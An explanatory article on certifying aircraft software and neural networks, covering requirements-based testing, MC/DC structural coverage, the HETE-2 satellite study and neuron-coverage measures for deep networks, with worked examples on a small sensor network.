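# Certifying that a neural network's behaviour has been tested and understood before release

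## What has to be shown before release

To certify a product, a regulator examines the evidence that it is safe enough to enter service. In civil aviation, certification covers software as well as engines and wings. The basic rule in the United States is that equipment must perform its intended function "under all foreseeable operating conditions". *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a joint study by aircraft makers, their suppliers, NASA and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), starts from that rule. NASA goes further for its own software. The top objective in its *Software Assurance Objectives Hierarchy* is software that performs "what is intended, only what is intended, and only in the intended manner".

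A developer can show that a program does what it should by running it and looking at the result. Showing that it does only what it should is harder, because the developer needs some understanding of everything the program could do.

A developer may make two different claims about a behaviour. The first is that it has been tested, meaning that tests triggered it and someone recorded what happened. To claim that the behaviour is also understood, someone must be able to explain why it occurs and what else would follow from the same cause.

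With ordinary software, testing and understanding mostly go together. A programmer wrote each line for a reason, and the project records that reason so that a reviewer can trace the line back to it. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted to fit examples. Testers can run a network as easily as any other program, but Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, assume that nobody can in practice map those numbers to the functions they carry out. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) had already treated understanding as a separate item on the certification list, under which developers would associate individual neurons with the conditions that activate them.

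### Requirements, tests and assurance levels

Suppose a component compares two sensors that measure the same thing. Its requirement, the written statement of what it must do, is to output the gap between the two readings and never output more than 2.

A test runs the software once on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. For the sensor component, readings of 0.9 and 0.4 should give 0.5. In a requirements-based test, both the input and the right answer come from the requirement, not from the code, because an answer worked out from the code would repeat the code's mistakes. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, each requirement needs tests of normal operation and robustness tests, which use abnormal inputs. Chen adds that every test must trace back to its requirement. A robustness test for the sensor component might feed in 3 and 0, which a failing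 sensor could produce, and check that the output does not exceed 2.

A set of tests is adequate if it is good enough to support the claim that rests on it. Under DO-178C, as Dmitriev and colleagues describe it, reviewers confirm that every requirement has tests, then look for code that those tests never ran. Such code may contain a function nobody asked for, or it may point to a missing test or requirement. Engineers call this search structural coverage analysis, and its most demanding form is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Full coverage does not prove that a program is correct, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls it arguable whether running every statement ensures correctness.

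Unintended behaviour is behaviour that no requirement specifies, but engineers define its scope differently. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the FAA has described it as whatever a model outputs when the input falls outside the operating domain, the stated range of conditions for the system's use. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) also looks for it inside the domain, in the gaps between training examples. One of his examples is a collision-avoidance network that always turned the aircraft away from another that was dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming one at minimum distance. Under the FAA's description, such a failure inside the domain would count as an error in the intended behaviour. Under either definition, tests written from requirements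 find the problem only if one of them happens to cover it. The current standard for whole aircraft systems therefore emphasises deliberately testing for unintended behaviour while engineers integrate the parts, according to SAE International's *Constructing a Development Assurance Plan for Integrated Systems* (2026).

How much of this work a developer must do depends on the assurance level, which follows from how bad a failure would be. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. At level D, which covers minor failures, Cofer describes the software as a black box: the developer tests that it meets its requirements, says very little about how it works inside, and shows nothing about unintended function. From level C upwards, the developer must also write detailed requirements for the design and check the program against them.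 So testing the behaviour can be enough at level D, and the need to understand it grows with the harm a failure could do.

### How a network computes, and what training can miss

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers using units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, sometimes adds a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. Redman and colleagues describe a common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result goes to the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. Engineers call the layers between the input and the output hidden layers.

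Two hidden units are enough for the sensor component. With readings x1 and x2, the network is:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

The first hidden unit has weights 1 and −1, the second has weights −1 and 1, and the output y is the sum of the two units. At most one hidden unit is above zero at any time, so y is the absolute difference between the readings.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Meets the requirement? |
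| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | no, above 2 |

In a real project, developers choose the layout and collect examples with known right answers, and a training procedure sets the weights instead of a person typing them in. Suppose that partway through training the output multiplies h1 by 0.6 where it should multiply by 1. On the readings 0.9 and 0.4 the network gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the right answer is 0.5. A loss function turns the error into a penalty, here its square, 0.04. The procedure then works out how the penalty would change if each weight changed a little. For this weight the penalty falls at a rate of 0.2 as the weight rises, so with a step size of 0.5 the procedure raises the weight from 0.6 to 0.7. The network now gives 0.35, which is closer to the right answer. After many such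 steps over many examples, the weight settles near 1. The developers supplied only examples of the rule "output the gap" and never entered the rule itself.

The network did not learn the cap at 2 because the training readings all lay between 0 and 1. The gap never passed 1, so no example could penalise an output above 2. A slightly larger network would have met the whole requirement. It would have two more hidden units, max(0, x1 − x2 − 2) and max(0, x2 − x1 − 2), both subtracted from the output so that y stops at 2. But the extra units are zero on every training reading, so the two networks give the same answers and receive the same penalty, and the data provide no basis for choosing the correct one.

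The usual check on a trained network would miss this as well. Developers hold back part of their data for testing, but readings from the same recordings also lie between 0 and 1, and the network gets every one of them right. Those tests even exercise both hidden units; the first two rows of the table are enough for that. Someone who understands the network does better. Its output is the gap with nothing to stop it growing, so readings of 3 and 0 must give 3. That is a prediction about an input nobody has tried, and one run confirms it. (A tester who worked from the written requirement would have caught the fault too, provided the chosen readings were more than 2 apart.)

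Tests are still needed once a network is understood, because an explanation covers the network as written down. Developers train the network on powerful computers and then move it to small processors on the aircraft, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this move can introduce subtle discrepancies. Someone has to run the installed system to find them.

This network also has only six weights, so anyone can read them and see what they do. Engineers can extract the weights and connections of a large network just as easily, but, as Redman and colleagues point out, these numbers do not describe the intended behaviour.

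### An advisory network and a language model

Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, has built Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests a good altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network instead of a conventional algorithm that needs far more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as a deliberately modest trial, at level D and with the pilot always in the loop. Collins described to the FAA the network's design and operating domain, its training data and procedure, and its test results against the function's requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could show compliance, and the FAA approved a document recording the method.

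This is an easy case for three reasons. The conventional algorithm can supply a right answer to compare with the network's. Cofer thinks developers may be able to demonstrate the absence of unintended function in networks like this, which have a few well-defined numerical inputs. Collins also freezes the network after training. One of its engineers told an industry panel, which Evans (2025) covered in *Certifying the Future*, "Same input, same output every time." Freezing makes test results repeatable, but it doesn't show how the network behaves on untested inputs; the two-unit network, for example, also gives the same output every time, including 3 for the inputs 3 and 0.

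The rules for more critical functions are unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not accept learned components at levels A or B at first, and ED-324, the planned industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, will initially cover only levels C and D. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to comments on them.

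EASA's existing guidance calls for something close to both claims. Under learning assurance, developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements and can handle inputs that were not in its training data. Under explainability, they must give people usable information on how the system produces its results. Engineers and auditors need information that lets them justify the model's behaviour, while pilots need different information to decide whether to act on its advice. Where nobody can fully understand the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

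American researchers are trying another approach for the strictest level. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) work through a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre line of the runway after touchdown. They base their safety argument on three properties, Intent, Correctness and Innocuity. Intent means that the behaviour the developers have defined is "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior" (NASA, 2022). Correctness means that the product does what they defined. Innocuity means that whatever else it does causes no unacceptable harm. This is less strict than NASA's "only", since harmless extra behaviour may stay, but someone still has to identify that behaviour before judging it harmless.

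A general-purpose language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, is a much harder case. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then to follow instructions and decline some of them. It can have many billions of weights. Its input can be any text, and people use the same model to draft contracts, write code and ask about symptoms. The gap between two sensor readings has one right value, but nobody has written down the right output for most of what people ask a language model, so a tester has few requirements to work from.

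Interpretability research tries to supply the missing understanding by examining what happens inside a network. Researchers record the activity of a model's units while it processes text, and look for patterns that stand for something recognisable, such as a particular city or a mistake in a piece of code. One widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a few such patterns at a time. This work requires access to the inside of the model, which many people who have to judge commercial models do not have. Companies overwhelmingly deploy proprietary models as black boxes, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes, so an outside assessor sees only the text that goes in and comes out.

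## How structural coverage works in safety-critical software

DO-178C sets the order of the work. Developers write high-level requirements for what the software must do and low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Testers then derive tests from both and run them. Coverage analysis comes last, and the developers must account for every part of the code that the tests missed.

The drafters of the 2011 standard, DO-178C, accepted formal proof as an alternative to some testing. They revised the previous version, DO-178B, "without raising the bar", according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012). So *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) remains a good guide to the coverage step, although it was written for DO-178B.

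To measure coverage, a tool usually adds small instructions called probes to the program to record which parts run. The probes change the program, so the developer also runs the same tests on the original and checks that the results match.

Tests written from requirements can miss code because programmers make choices that the requirements leave open. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a program that monitors a stop light. One programmer writes "red is on if the red lamp is lit". Another writes "red is on if the green lamp is off and the yellow lamp is off". The tester works from the requirement and does not know which version is in the program. One test with red lit and one with green lit are enough for the first version, but in the second they never show whether the yellow lamp matters. (The second version also reports red when all three lamps have failed, which nobody asked for.)

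The committee behind the standard explained in an official commentary that if tests show every intended function works, and coverage analysis shows that those tests reach all the code, the code is less likely to contain unintended functions. In the current edition, quoted in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the committee cautiously describes coverage as "a means to support demonstration of absence of unintended functions".

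*Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (Zaeske, Albini and colleagues, 2024) describes coverage as a way to verify the tests, which in turn verify the software. Coverage does not show that any output is right, because the tool would report the same percentage if the tester never looked at the results. The committee therefore counts code as exercised only when someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirement. Coverage also cannot reveal a feature that the programmer forgot, because that feature has no code for the tool to report as unrun.

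If the tests leave some code unrun, any test the developer adds must come from a requirement, as the existing tests did. The developer may not read the unrun code and invent an input that reaches it.

### What the developer does about a gap

*SWE-189*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook, lists four possible causes of a gap in the coverage report. Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools, explains what to do about them.

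| Cause | What has happened | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing test | The code serves a requirement, but no test tries it | Add a test derived from that requirement |
| Missing requirement | The code does something necessary that nobody wrote down | Write the requirement, then test it |
| Dead code | No requirement asks for the code and the software does not need it | Remove it |
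| Deactivated code | The code is there for another configuration of the product | Justify its presence and make sure it cannot run by accident |

NASA is more lenient than Rapita about dead code. It allows a project to leave dead code in place and untested, but the project should make sure that the code never runs.

The software that pointed HETE-2, a small science satellite, had coverage gaps with three of these causes. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, measured its coverage after the testers had finished the tests based on the specification. The testers had forgotten the case where the satellite enters one stage of its deployment with its solar paddles already open. When they added that test, the software behaved correctly. The program also replaced any battery-line reading below 1 volt or above 100 volts with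 a standard 28 volts. This sensible precaution was not in the specification, so nobody had tested it. One function for limiting the current-driven magnets never ran, because another part of the program already applied the limit.

Some useful code is hard to test. Chen (2023), in *Research on Software Test Coverage Analysis Methods Under DO-178C*, mentions protective code such as an "else" branch that no valid state of the program can reach. NASA lets a project use analysis, inspection or a design review instead of testing to confirm that such code would behave as expected.

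### Statements, decisions and conditions

How much counts as "reached" depends on the measure. Suppose a cockpit alarm must sound if the crew presses its test button (A), or if the aircraft is low (B) and its landing gear is up (C). The program contains one line of logic for this:

if A or (B and C) then sound the alarm

The expression A or (B and C) is a decision. A, B and C are its conditions, each of which is true or false and contains no "and" or "or". Below, FTT stands for a test in which A is false and B and C are true.

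Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. The single test TFT achieves this because it makes the alarm sound, which runs every statement. Decision coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false, and the tests to use every entry and exit point of the program. Adding the test FFT achieves this. But B is false and C is true in both tests, so a program that checked only the button would also pass them.

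For MC/DC, tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. This takes four tests:

| Test | Button pressed (A) | Aircraft low (B) | Gear up (C) | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTT | no | yes | yes | sounds |
| FFT | no | no | yes | silent |
| FTF | no | yes | no | silent |
| TFT | yes | no | yes | sounds |

Tests FTT and FFT differ only in B, and the alarm changes between them, so B affects the alarm. FTT and FTF show the same for C, and TFT and FFT show it for A. A program that ignored any of the three conditions would fail at least one of these tests.

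DO-178C requires more of these measures as the assurance level rises.

| Level | Coverage the tests must achieve |
| --- | --- |
| A | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Statement and decision |
| C | Statement |
| D | None of the program's structure, only of the high-level requirements |

Testing every combination of conditions would be more thorough than MC/DC, but it takes 2ⁿ tests for n conditions, while MC/DC usually needs at least n + 1. The alarm would need eight tests instead of four. Hayhurst and colleagues report figures from five level A systems in 1995, which included decisions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. Such decisions are rare. About 81% of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions in those systems had a single condition, and for these MC/DC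 requires no more than decision coverage.

Chen shows that random inputs achieve less coverage on stricter measures. After 100 random inputs to TCAS, a small collision-avoidance program, statement coverage was 91%, decision coverage was 62.5% and MC/DC was 43%. After 1,000 inputs, the figures were 98.5%, 93.8% and 83.8%. Statement coverage could not reach 100% because the program contained unreachable code.

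Other industries use the same measures. NASA's *SWE-219* requires full MC/DC for all the agency's safety-critical software, however small the project, unless a technical authority approves an exception. It also lists ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, as a standard with MC/DC at ASIL D. ASILs, automotive safety integrity levels, run the other way from aviation's, so D is the strictest. Both standards therefore attach MC/DC to their most demanding level. (NASA's list gives levels A and B for aircraft, but the aviation standard requires MC/DC only at A.)

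### What full MC/DC leaves open

Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes (A or B) and C. The four tests above still pass. They also still give full MC/DC on the faulty line, since each of the same pairs shows that one condition changes the outcome. The coverage report shows no problem, even though the alarm's test button does nothing when the landing gear is down. A crew checking the alarm on the ground would find this fault at once.

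The tests miss the fault because they cover only four of the eight combinations, and the wrong version differs from the right one only on two of the other four, TTF and TFF. Chen works through the same decision with TTF in place of TFT. That set also has four tests and full MC/DC, but it would catch the misplaced brackets. So two test sets with identical coverage can differ in the faults they find.

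MC/DC can also miss errors in conditions that compare numbers. Hayhurst and colleagues note that if a requirement sets a limit of 5,000, inputs of −30,000 and 30,000 make the condition true and then false, which is enough to satisfy MC/DC. A program with the limit mistyped as 500 would pass the same tests. Good tests based on the requirement would use values just below, at and just above the limit.

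In other cases the coverage report does lead to a fault that every test has missed. In another of the tutorial's examples, the output should be true if A is true and exactly one of B and C is true. The programmer types B where A should be, and four tests that reviewers have accepted as adequate all pass. Those tests would give full MC/DC on correct code, but they don't on the faulty code, because when B is false the second part of the expression cannot affect the output. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the mistake.

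### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

In each of the three pairs of tests for the alarm, one condition changes and the other two stay fixed. Engineers call this unique-cause MC/DC. Because the outcome also changes, the condition that changed must be the cause, and nobody has to analyse the logic to establish this.

Masking MC/DC allows other conditions to change too, as long as they cannot affect the outcome. If the testers had TFF instead of TFT, they could compare it with FFT, where the alarm is silent. A and C both differ between these tests, but B is false in both, so "B and C" is false whatever C is, and only A can have set off the alarm. Under the unique-cause rule, the testers would need a fifth test, FFF.

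Masking also solves a problem with repeated conditions. In (A and B) or (A and C), the standard counts the two As as separate conditions, but changing one always changes the other. If B is true and C is false, the second bracket stays false whatever the value of A, so changing A shows the effect of the first A alone.

DO-178B described only the unique-cause method. In 2001, a paper for the certification authorities, reprinted by Hayhurst and colleagues, argued for accepting masking as well, and DO-178C now does. DO-178C's definition, as Chen quotes it, lets testers hold fixed only the other conditions "that could affect the outcome". John Chilenski of Boeing compared how well the two methods detect errors and found no significant difference, but the 2001 paper advised against relying on his comparison, partly because nobody had yet reviewed it.

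### How the count depends on the code and the tool

A coverage percentage depends on how the program is written. The decision (B or C) and D needs four tests for MC/DC. If the programmer first stores "B or C" in a variable and combines it with D on the next line, three tests are enough, although the logic is the same. Code split into many small decisions is therefore easier to cover. On HETE-2, only 11% of decisions combined several conditions, and Dupuy and Leveson found MC/DC little harder to achieve there than decision coverage. They also warned that the chains of nested "if" statements that kept this figure low are harder to read and more prone to errors.

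Newer programming languages make it less clear what counts as a decision. In Rust, a programmer can compare data with a pattern, which the compiler turns into a series of hidden comparisons. Pattern matching does not fit DO-178C's literal definition of a decision, but Zaeske and colleagues argue that it should count as one wherever the match can fail, since the program then branches on it. When they wrote in 2024, Rust had no tool for measuring MC/DC.

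Coverage tools can be wrong. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007) identified 31 coverage tools on the market, ran a trial set of checks on three of them, and found anomalies in all three. A developer who relies on such a tool without checking its output must first qualify it, which means showing that it can be trusted for the job.

The program that runs also differs from the program as written, because a compiler translates the source code into machine instructions and one line can become several. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests that reach every source statement in some logic-heavy programs may reach 75% or less of the machine instructions. At level A, the developer must therefore verify any instructions the compiler added that don't trace to a source line. Rapita Systems notes that people often call this a "hidden"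 activity of the standard, perhaps because it sits under an objective about coverage.

### Whether coverage finds faults

Hayhurst and colleagues stress that MC/DC is meant to judge the tests, not to detect errors. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports that many respondents to an industry survey considered the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

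The HETE-2 study is one of the few on real aerospace software. The program had about 6,000 lines of C and ten operating modes. The testers first tested each mode from its specification, using a simulator of the satellite and its surroundings. Dupuy and Leveson then measured MC/DC and designed further tests to fill the gaps, most of which were in error-handling code. Measuring coverage and designing these tests took about 40% of all testing time.

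Most of the extra tests passed, but the work exposed several faults. The program crashed when given a wrong value for the choice of magnetic sensor. A permanent failure of one sun sensor made it discard the data from all of them. The most important fault concerned the solar paddles. The program had once stored their state as 0 for closed and 1 for open. The developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so "all open" became 15, but some parts of the program still checked for 1. With the paddles open, those parts used the wrong figures for the satellite's inertia, but these were close enough to the right ones that the simulations looked normal. The tests revealed the fault because they could not produce both true and false results for the condition "equals 1".

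Dupuy and Leveson conclude that MC/DC found errors that a weaker measure would have missed, but their evidence for this is thin. Only one problem required MC/DC to find it, and that problem would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would also have exposed the paddle fault, though they attribute this to the programmer happening to use an "or" there instead of an "and". They did not compare their results with those of a team that spent the same time on more tests from the specification. They present the study as a single data point.

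In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) used far more test sets and artificial faults than earlier researchers. They generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, one of them with 724,000 lines. They then planted small faults, such as a changed operator, and counted how many each set detected. Larger sets cover more code and also detect more faults, so coverage and detection would rise together even if coverage itself contributed nothing. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was only low to moderate. Stricter measures of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones.

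Yiqun Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, reject this way of controlling for size in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that size is not a confounding variable and that sorting test sets into groups of equal size makes comparisons unrealistic. The dispute is about how much credit coverage deserves, and neither side treats a high percentage as proof that the tests are good.

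The results are worse when a tool generates tests only to raise the coverage percentage. Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015), in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, compared such tests with random ones on seven systems. Random sets of the same size often found at least as many faults. Coverage worked better as a way to select from random tests than as a target for test generation, with the selected sets finding up to 13.5% more faults.

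These findings are compatible with the HETE-2 results because the benefit in HETE-2 came from people investigating the gaps in coverage. They checked each piece of unexecuted code against the specification and worked out why no test had reached it. A tool that only searches for an input to reach the code skips that work, so a reviewer has much less reason to trust the resulting coverage percentage.

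### Code without a traceable purpose

The investigation works only if someone can find out what the code is for, which is already difficult with software a developer has bought. NASA says projects often cannot achieve full MC/DC on commercial operating systems, so they rely on the vendor's certification and testing. DO-395, a supplement to DO-178C on commercial and open-source software, was still in preparation in June 2026 (FAA, 2026).

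In a 2022 talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer explained that engineers associate unintended behaviour in ordinary software with something identifiable, such as particular lines of code. In a neural network, such behaviour may come from the training data.

A programmer would write the sensor component's cap as "if the gap is above 2, output 2". If no test had a gap above 2, the coverage report would show that the cap had never run. The four-unit network that meets the same requirement has no such line, because its cap exists only in the weights. All its hidden units share one short routine, whose only decision is whether a sum is negative. On readings of 0.9 and 0.4, the first unit's sum is positive and the other three are negative, so that single test runs every line of the routine and takes the decision both ways. The report then shows 100% MC/DC even though the cap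 hasn't been tested.

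## Measuring coverage on neurons, and whether it finds faults

The two-unit network has no cap and breaks its requirement, yet it gets the same perfect report from one test with readings of 1 and 0. According to Sun, Huang and colleagues in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the general reason is that a network's flow of control is too simple to reflect what it learned in training. Cofer (2023) and Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point about networks for aircraft.

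Researchers have therefore tried measuring test coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code. Since 2017 they have proposed at least a dozen such measures, hoping that tests that exercise more of a network's internal activity are more likely to expose its faults.

### Counting active units

The first measure, neuron coverage, came with DeepXplore, a 2017 tool for testing networks. As Junjie Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, describe it, a unit counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t on at least one test. Write v(n, x) for the output of unit n on input x, and N for the number of hidden units. Then:

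neuron coverage = (number of units with v(n, x) > t on some test x) / N

With t = 0.5, two tests give 100% neuron coverage of the two-unit network, since readings of 1 and 0 activate the first unit and readings of 0 and 1 activate the second. Both tests pass, because the gap is 1 and the output is 1. But on readings of 5 and 0 the network returns 5, although the requirement allows no more than 2.

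The four-unit network, which meets the requirement, gets a lower score. Its two extra units stay at zero until the gap passes 2, so the same two tests activate only half of its units. The measure is useful here, because a tester who asked why two units were idle would soon try readings more than 2 apart. In the faulty network no unit is idle, because the units that should produce the cap are missing, like a feature that a programmer forgot to write.

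The percentage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts through Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Neuron coverage was 96.6% with a threshold of 0.25, 60.3% with 0.5 and 37.1% with 0.75. Statement coverage has no threshold, because a statement either ran or did not.

With a low threshold, almost any set of tests gives high neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues count a unit as active if its sum is zero or above. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then measured coverage using only pictures of the digit 0. Neuron coverage was above 90% for every network.

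### Finer measures of each unit

DeepGauge, a set of measures from 2018, replaces the single threshold with a range of outputs for each unit. To find these ranges, the tester runs the training data through the network and records each unit's lowest and highest output.

For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides each unit's range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

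k-multisection coverage = (number of sections reached) / (k × N)

Boundary coverage concerns the regions outside the range:

boundary coverage = (units pushed below their lowest training output + units pushed above their highest) / (2 × N)

A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper region and divides by N. Top-k coverage is the share of units that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

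Suppose the gaps in the training data for the two-unit network ran from 0 to 1, so that each unit's output did too. With ten sections per unit, 18 tests reach all 20 sections. They use gaps of 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, first with one sensor higher and then with the other. The lowest section of each unit needs no test of its own, because each unit outputs zero whenever the other is active. All 18 tests pass. They are more thorough than the two tests for neuron coverage, but they all fall within the range where the network was already right.

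Boundary coverage at least requires tests outside that range. But readings of 1.5 and 0 push the first unit above its highest training output, and readings of 0 and 1.5 do the same for the second. These two tests complete the upper half of the measure, and again both pass. The lower half can't be covered, because a ReLU unit never outputs less than zero, so this network can never score more than 50% on boundary coverage.

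### Sign-sign coverage

None of these measures considers how one unit affects another. Sun and colleagues wanted something closer to MC/DC, in which tests show that each condition can change a decision on its own. In their version, a unit in one layer plays the part of the condition and a unit in the next layer plays the decision. Each unit has a sign, positive if its sum before the activation function is zero or above, and negative otherwise. Two tests cover a pair of units (i, j) if, between one test and the other:

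- unit i changes sign
- every other unit in i's layer keeps its sign
- unit j, in the next layer, changes sign

Sign-sign coverage is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover. Three related measures replace one or both of the sign changes with a large change in value, and the developer decides what counts as large.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small network in which three units, here called a, b and c, feed a unit d in the next layer. The table gives their sums before the activation function.

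| Input | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Only a changes sign in the first layer, and d changes sign too, so the two inputs cover the pair (a, d). But most of the change in d comes from b. Unit d adds 2 times the output of a, −7 times the output of b and 1 times the output of c. It falls by 14.8, of which 14 comes from b, whose output rose from 0 to 2, and only 0.8 from a. If a had stayed at 0.4, d would have been −13.2 and would still have changed sign. Unique-cause MC/DC avoids this problem by keeping every other condition fixed. Sign-sign coverage fixes only the signs of the other units, so changes in their values can cause the sign change in d.

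In the two-unit network, no set of tests can cover either of the pairs that link a hidden unit to the output, because the output is never below zero and so never changes sign. The hidden units' signs also normally change together, because their sums are x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. One can change without the other only when a test has equal readings. Both sums are then zero, which counts as positive, so moving from readings of 1 and 0 to readings of 0.5 and 0.5 changes only the second unit's sign.

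If a tool counted zero as negative instead, three tests with readings of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) would cover both pairs. Coverage of the same network would rise from 0% to 100% because of this convention, and all three tests would pass.

Sun and colleagues prove that a set of tests with full sign-sign coverage also has full neuron coverage. A still stronger measure requires one test for every combination of active and inactive units that an input can produce. An earlier version of their work, *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018), describes full coverage on that measure as NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. The two-unit network has only three combinations: first unit positive, second unit positive, or a tie. The same three tests cover them all and still miss the fault.

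Every measure that records only which units are active fails in this way. Whenever the first reading is higher, the network computes x1 − x2 with the same units active, whether the gap is 1 or 5. The coverage report is therefore the same for the input that works and the one that fails.

### Surprise and spread

Two later approaches use the amount of activity as well as its pattern. Surprise coverage is based on how unusual each test is compared with the training data. The likelihood-based version estimates how common each pattern of activity in a chosen layer was during training, and gives rarer patterns a higher surprise value. The distance-based version works only for networks that sort inputs into classes. It measures the distance from the test's activity to that of the closest training example in the same class, then divides this by the distance from that example to its nearest neighbour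 in another class.

The tester then sets a lower and an upper limit on surprise, divides the interval into n equal sections, and counts the sections that at least one test reaches:

surprise coverage = (number of sections reached) / n

Readings of 5 and 0 would have very high surprise values for the two-unit network, since no unit went above 1 in training. If the upper limit is high enough to include them, full surprise coverage requires the tester to try large gaps, which reveals the missing cap. But the upper limit is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in tests of a traffic-sign reader. A tester who set it just above the surprise values of the training data would also exclude 5 and 0. To set it correctly, the tester has to know which readings the sensors can produce, and that can't be determined from the network's activity.

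Layer-wise distribution coverage, or NLC, measures how widely the activity in each layer spreads over the whole set of tests. For every two units i and j in a layer, it uses their covariance, which is the average over all tests of

(v(i, x) − average of v(i)) × (v(j, x) − average of v(j))

When i = j, this is the variance of a single unit. NLC is the sum of the absolute values of all these variances and covariances over all layers. For the two-unit network with readings of (1, 0) and (0, 1), each unit has a variance of 0.25 and the covariance between them is −0.25. The covariance is counted twice, once in each order, so the total is 1.

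Adding the test (5, 0) raises the total to about 6.2, so a search for higher NLC would move towards the fault. Adding (0.5, 0.5) lowers it to 0.67, because both units are at zero on that input and the activity is less spread out. In ordinary software, an extra test never reduces coverage. NLC also has no maximum, so a reviewer cannot ask for 100% or treat any value as enough.

The NLC+ variant avoids the drop by ignoring tests that would lower the total. The result then depends on the order in which the tests arrive, as Ren and colleagues point out. Another recent measure, causality-aware coverage, treats the connections between units as cause-and-effect links and counts how many of these links could be recovered from the units' activity alone.

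### Whether higher coverage goes with more wrong answers

Researchers need known faults to judge these measures, but a trained network doesn't come with a list of them. Most early work used adversarial inputs instead. An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong answer. Researchers don't have to label it by hand, because they assume the right answer is the same as before the change.

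Sun and colleagues built tests for their ten digit-reading networks by searching for pairs of inputs that would raise sign-sign coverage. The tests reached 86.7% to 100% coverage, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the pairs were adversarial. The researchers took this as a sign that the measure is useful. However, their search also kept the change to each picture as small as possible, which itself favours adversarial inputs, so the figures do not show how much coverage contributed to finding them.

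Sign-sign coverage for one set of pairs was 99.7% on a digit-reading network and 100% on a much smaller one. The share of adversarial inputs was 1.6% on the larger network and 7.6% on the smaller, and a separate attack confirmed that the smaller network was easier to fool. Coverage was slightly higher on the worse network, so the useful information came from counting the failures.

Earlier researchers had often supported their measures by adding adversarial inputs to a set of tests and noting that coverage rose. Junjie Chen and his co-authors suspected that any extra inputs would have the same effect. They started with 5,000 pictures, which gave k-multisection coverage of 58.53% on a network that recognises objects. Adding 5,000 adversarial pictures raised coverage to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary ones instead raised it to 64.50%.

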